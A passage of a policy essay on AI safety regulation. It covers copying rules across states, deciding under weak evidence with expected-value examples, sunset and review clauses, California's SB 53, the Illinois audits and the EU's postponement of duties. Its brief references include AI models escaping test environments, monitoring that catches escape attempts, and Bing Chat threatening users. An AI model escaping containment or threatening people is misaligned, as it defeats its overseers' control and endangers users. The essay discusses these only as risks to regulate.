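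### When copying makes sense

A government can have good reasons to copy a rule even if it has learned nothing about the rule's effects. Matching rules can save developers money, because a developer that faces one definition of an incident can train its staff once and use the same form in every state. New York and Illinois, like California, also let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Three similar state laws are also easier to merge into a federal law than three conflicting ones. Dunne describes a draft bill, proposed by two members of Congress in June 2026, that would turn the states' approach into federal law.

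Matching another government's rule may save developers less than it seems. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only its documents, which is cheap compared with building the model. Others reply that safety measures often require changes to the model itself, in which case conflicting rules would cost much more. Incident reporting is mostly paperwork, so cost is a fairly weak reason to keep a poor definition of an incident, but a better reason to agree on how developers must secure or test their models.

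Copying also lets a small government borrow expertise. California's law, for example, drew on an expert working group that few states could assemble. Suppose a large state's study of a rule is right 80 percent of the time, and a small state's own study would be right 60 percent of the time. Whenever the two disagree, the small state should follow the large state's study, so its own would never change its decision and it might as well save the money. But if every state reasons this way, they will all depend on a single study. Small states could instead spend the money on checking one part of that study that nobody else has examined.

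The best argument for copying a definition is that it produces common data. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to address if everyone works from a shared factual record. If New York counted every escape from a test environment and Illinois counted only those that caused injuries, adding or comparing their totals would be meaningless. Common definitions also help officials recognize when all three states have received reports of the same event. The shared record would still not cover the EU. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison in which Gomez and colleagues found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in EU law.

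States can collect comparable data without all missing the same incidents. They could all count the existing four kinds of incident in the same way, and each could add one kind of its own. New York might add any unauthorized access by an AI agent to an outside system, and Illinois any theft of a model, whether or not anyone got hurt. If New York's addition turned up serious events that the four shared kinds had missed, New York could document them, which would give the other states a reason to copy the addition.

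CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the three laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. A legislator in either state could fairly argue that a matching bill would be cheaper to comply with or easier to compare, but the number of states that already have such a law does not prove that it works.

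## Deciding now and revising the rule later

Legislators have to vote on AI rules even when they can learn little from how other states voted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess, and a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

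### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments act. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that any "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses.

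*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a government that sets too high a standard of evidence may never get the evidence it asks for. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause. There is no data on harms that have never happened before. AI companies also fund or employ many of the people who study AI. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades to delay regulation.

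Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Neither does the tobacco comparison, which shows only that people can abuse a demand for evidence.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what companies may put in food. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, document tests or report incidents, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count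 in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, which recommends "evidence-generating" policies such as disclosure and incident reporting. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues count prediction, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm.

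They still want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines. Marginal risk is worth considering for any rule, but measuring it should not be a precondition for acting. Nobody can measure the marginal risk of a failure that has never happened, so a government that insisted on the measurement would wait indefinitely.

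Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the downsides of process rules. They call the downside of requiring some companies to register models unnecessarily "practically negligible", which seems right for registration. Incident reporting is riskier because it can discourage companies from testing. But lawyers already advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, in case the documents turn up in a lawsuit, so many of those records will never exist unless a law requires them.

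### How sure an official needs to be

How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. Suppose that a rule costs a jurisdiction $1 billion a year and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. Without the rule, disasters strike at the running example's rate of 0.05 a year. If the rule works, it halves that rate and saves 0.025 × $100 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. If p is the chance that it works, the rule pays for itself when

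p × $2.5 billion > $1 billion, or p > 0.4

An official who thinks the rule has an even chance of working should therefore adopt it. A process rule that cost $50 million a year would be worth adopting even with a 2 percent chance of halving the rate, while one that cost $2 billion would need an 80 percent chance. Bommasani and his co-authors were right to ask for more evidence before highly committal policies, but the same reasoning supports adopting cheap rules on very little evidence.

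The answer also depends on the guesses. If disasters were ten times rarer, the $1 billion rule, even if certain to work, would pay for itself only if a disaster cost more than $400 billion.

Suppose the official adopts the rule and waits. Ten jurisdiction-years without a disaster raise the chance that the rule works from 50 to 56 percent, so the official keeps it. One disaster in those ten years would instead lower the chance to 39 percent, just below the threshold, and the official would drop the rule.

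This is a weak reason to repeal the rule. At 39 percent, keeping it loses about $23 million a year on average, which is roughly 2 percent of the rule's cost and could easily be less than repeal would cost. An official who had started at 51 percent instead of 50 would still keep the rule.

The calculation also assumes that the official knows how dangerous the world is without the rule. In reality a disaster is evidence about the danger as well as about the rule. Suppose that the official thinks the rate without the rule is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.02 a year, which still averages 0.05:

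| Record under the rule | Expected saving per year, if the official is sure the rate is 0.05 | Expected saving per year, if it may be 0.08 or 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 10 quiet jurisdiction-years | $1.41 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 10 jurisdiction-years with one disaster | $0.98 billion | $1.32 billion |
| 60 quiet jurisdiction-years | $2.04 billion | $0.96 billion |

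The rule costs $1 billion a year, so the two officials reach opposite decisions in the last two rows. After one disaster, the unsure official would keep the rule, despite thinking it has only a 41 percent chance of working. The chance that the danger is high has risen from 50 to 71 percent, and a rule that may not work is worth more when there is more harm to prevent. After 60 quiet jurisdiction-years, the unsure official is 67 percent confident that the rule works but would repeal it, because they think there is only a 10 percent chance that the danger was ever high.

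Before repealing or keeping a rule because of one event, a legislature should ask what the event shows about the danger and whether the rule's safeguards were in place and failed. An inquiry can answer the second question, and the answer could change an official's view of the rule much more than the number of disasters does. Legislatures find it hard to ask these questions in the weeks after a disaster, when they tend to overreact.

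### Harm that nobody can undo

The example treats a disaster as a one-time loss after which society carries on. Some harms are permanent, and this changes the value of waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much it is worth in its natural state. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't restore the land if it develops it and then learns that this was a mistake. Preserving the land therefore has extra value, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks, because the government can use what it learns.

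Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument, since it supports caution about both powerful models and rules. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. A rule can also be hard to undo once companies have built their operations around it and an agency depends on it for its budget.

Suppose that in five years a government will know for certain whether the $1 billion rule works. If it works, it brings a net gain of $1.5 billion a year, and if not, it wastes $1 billion a year. Over 25 years, ignoring interest and starting from a 50 percent chance that the rule works, the choices compare like this:

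| Choice | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, and repeal in year five if it doesn't work | $16.25 billion |
| Wait five years for another state's results, and adopt only if it works | $15 billion |
| Adopt now, with no possibility of repeal | $6.25 billion |
| Wait five years, learn nothing because every state waited, then adopt permanently | $5 billion |

The ability to repeal a rule is worth $10 billion here, so a government should put effort into making its rules easy to revise. Waiting is nearly as good as adopting a revisable rule, but only if another government is willing to go first. Waiting looks worse if a disaster would be permanent. The chance of at least one disaster in the first five years is 22 percent without the rule and 12 percent under a rule that works. If society couldn't recover, whatever the government had learned by year five would be useless.

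It is optimistic to expect officials to know for certain after five years whether a rule works. Counting disasters would never give them that certainty, so they would have to rely on effects they can see early, such as whether safeguards hold in staged failures.

### Ways to build revision into a law

Laws rarely revise themselves. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that early design choices can persist for decades after people notice the risks. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, use the term "adaptive regulation" for a process that lets a government learn about a policy and adjust it as data comes in. Legislators have several ways to do this:

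| Tool | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it | A deadlocked legislature lets a good law lapse |
| Review date | An agency must reassess the rule every few years | The agency doesn't do it |
| Trigger fixed in advance | A measured result changes the duty without a new vote | People dispute the measurement |
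| Delegated rulemaking | The legislature sets the aim, and a regulator can change the details | The regulator lacks expertise or bends to the industry |
| Written prediction | Drafters record what the rule should change, and by when | Drafters predict something that would have happened anyway |

Sunset clauses can make laws lapse even when hardly anyone wants them to end. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, during a budget fight, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

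AI companies already use triggers in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches its "critical" level of danger until safeguards are adequate. But Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Even a numerical trigger can lead to disagreement when the measurement is close to the threshold, as when Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to describe a roughly twofold research speedup.

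Delegation is especially useful for technical definitions. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it runs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as update the threshold. A legislature could also make these changes by amending the statute, but probably not as often as the technology requires.

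Written predictions take little effort and would make the other tools work better. Before a law took effect, its drafters could write: "Within two years, monitoring at every covered developer should stop at least 85 percent of staged escapes, up from 75 percent. If it stops fewer than 80 percent, the regulator must propose a change within six months." Supporters could then no longer take credit for whatever happened to improve. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* similarly recommends that agencies sometimes design a rule so that they can test whether it works and readjust it easily.

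### How often reviews change a rule

Governments have promised for decades to review their rules, but mostly haven't done so. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and had gathered new evidence for that purpose. Of the 32 candidates they found, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five met both criteria. In six of the others, agencies had promised to review their rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any of these reviews had taken place.

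Some programmes managed only one of the two steps, learning what a rule did and revising it. McCray and colleagues describe "changing without learning", in which an agency alters or drops rules without finding out what effect they had. The opposite failure is "learning without changing". The federal road safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

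The Environmental Protection Agency's air quality standards are a good example of rules designed to be revised. Congress requires the agency to review them every five years. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after someone sued, but the reviews led it to tighten many of the standards and relax others. It revised the limit on airborne particles three times between 1980 and the late 2000s. The limit first covered all suspended particles. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the agency switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

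Nobody seems to have calculated how often reviews change rules in general. McCray and colleagues' figure of five out of 32 can't be used as that rate, because they found their candidates by asking around and counted programmes instead of individual reviews. But the air quality case shows that regular reviews can both tighten and loosen important rules.

In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides what to do about it, as when the NTSB investigates a crash and the FAA changes the rule. In the most prominent cases, the push came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. A scheduled review also gives researchers a reason to study the question, whereas few people will pay to find out whether a decision was right if everyone treats it as final. Before the particle reviews, Congress gave the agency more research money than it had requested.

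Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University later found at least 40 American statutes that require periodic reviews, and they too found that agencies carry out the reviews inconsistently. Their interviews, described in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), suggest that agencies are more likely to act when a statute requires review "every five years" than when it requires review "periodically". Agencies lack staff for reviews and dislike criticizing their own work. McCray and colleagues add that regulated companies may prefer a poor rule to a changing one.

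Penalties for skipping a review haven't solved this. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Sundown for the SUNSET Rule?*, Congress requires agencies to review many rules that affect small businesses every ten years and lets people sue when they don't, but almost nobody has. In January 2021 the US health department issued a harsher rule, under which its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. According to the Mercatus Center, the department soon turned against the rule, arguing that the reviews would take too much staff time from other priorities. It withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect.

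Statutes also rarely explain why they set one interval and not another. Bennear and Wiener recommend more frequent reviews where knowledge changes quickly and less frequent ones where reviews are expensive. In a simple version of this trade-off, a rule becomes outdated at a steady pace, and the interval with the lowest total cost is

best interval = √(2 × cost of one review ÷ yearly increase in the cost of being outdated)

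If a review costs $10 million, and each year without one adds $5 million to the annual cost of an outdated rule, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 10 ÷ 5), or two years. If the technology changed four times as fast, the best interval would be one year. A yearly review of the technical definitions in AI rules therefore seems reasonable, but a yearly verdict on whether a law prevents disasters would mostly reflect chance.

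### What the AI laws provide

California's SB 53 is a process regulation designed to be revised. Ziosi and co-authors describe it as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review annually which models and developers the law should cover, and the emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents. According to Bennear and Wiener, fixing these intervals in the statute makes the reviews more likely to happen. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to act to change the law.

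The larger gap is that neither California's yearly review nor the incident summary requires anyone to work out whether SB 53 has changed what developers do. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, distinguish three goals for a review: checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons for future rules. California's yearly review is mainly about relevance. Bennear and Wiener think progress on such reviews has been slow partly because governments give the job to institutions that don't suit the goal.

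California's first proposals for revising the law came in November 2026, before the first review was due, from an executive order that Newsom issued after the Hugging Face break-in. They include wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The last two would move California from process regulation to substantive regulation, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence.

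The Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. These are good evidence for stricter containment but little evidence on whether a cap on self-improvement would make anyone safer. METR's estimates of how much AI has accelerated research are more relevant, though they measure speed and not harm. The proposal is for a power to impose a cap, which is much less burdensome than a cap until someone uses it. Legislators could grant the power on condition that the regulator announces in advance which measurements would lead it to impose or lift a cap.

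Illinois's independent audits could supply much better evidence than a company's own reports. They start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, so officials will have a baseline if outsiders run the same staged tests on each developer in 2027 and again after the first audits. Other things will change in the meantime, so the comparison won't prove that audits caused any improvement. Illinois will also need competent auditors. California's new AB 1405 may help supply them, since it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Each audit covers only one company, so someone will still have to read all the audits together and consider whether the law should change.

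The European Union has made the biggest revision so far. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in August 2026. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are closer to the American frontier laws, went ahead.

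The evidence for the postponement was all about readiness. European standards bodies were well behind schedule on the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and many member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the duties. Those are real problems, and a government learns very little from enforcing a duty that nobody knows how to meet. But the EU had no evidence about whether the duties protect people, because they had never applied. The European Commission also wanted to cut companies' costs, and large companies had lobbied for a delay, so it's hard to tell how much the missing standards influenced the decision.

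Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with the later dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. These give companies certainty and prevent the Commission from delaying the duties by confirming late, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. Meanwhile, the EU loses 16 months of experience with the duties for uses such as hiring, so it will have less evidence for its next decision.

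### When success looks like needlessness

A rule that prevents a harm also removes the most visible reason for having the rule. The best-known American example, which ended in court, is the Voting Rights Act of 1965's requirement that places with a history of racial discrimination get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress gave this requirement an expiry date and kept renewing it. In 2006 it renewed the requirement for another 25 years but kept a formula that used data from 1972 and earlier to decide which places needed approval.

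In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, citing how much conditions had improved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this in her dissent to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Within hours of the ruling, Texas officials announced that they would enforce a voter identification law that the requirement had blocked.

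Both sides had a point. Data from 1972 couldn't show which places needed supervision in 2013, and Congress had passed up the chance to update it. But better conditions under the rule couldn't show that the rule was no longer needed. The official with 60 quiet jurisdiction-years has the same problem, because the rule may have worked or the danger may never have been large.

To tell whether a rule is preventing harm or is unnecessary, officials need to know how often its safeguards have something to stop. If developers' monitoring blocks 200 serious escape attempts by AI systems a year, the danger is real even though nobody has been hurt, and repealing the rule that requires the monitoring would be reckless. If the monitoring finds nothing for years but still catches the escapes that outsiders stage to test it, the rule may be unnecessary, and the legislature could reasonably let it expire.
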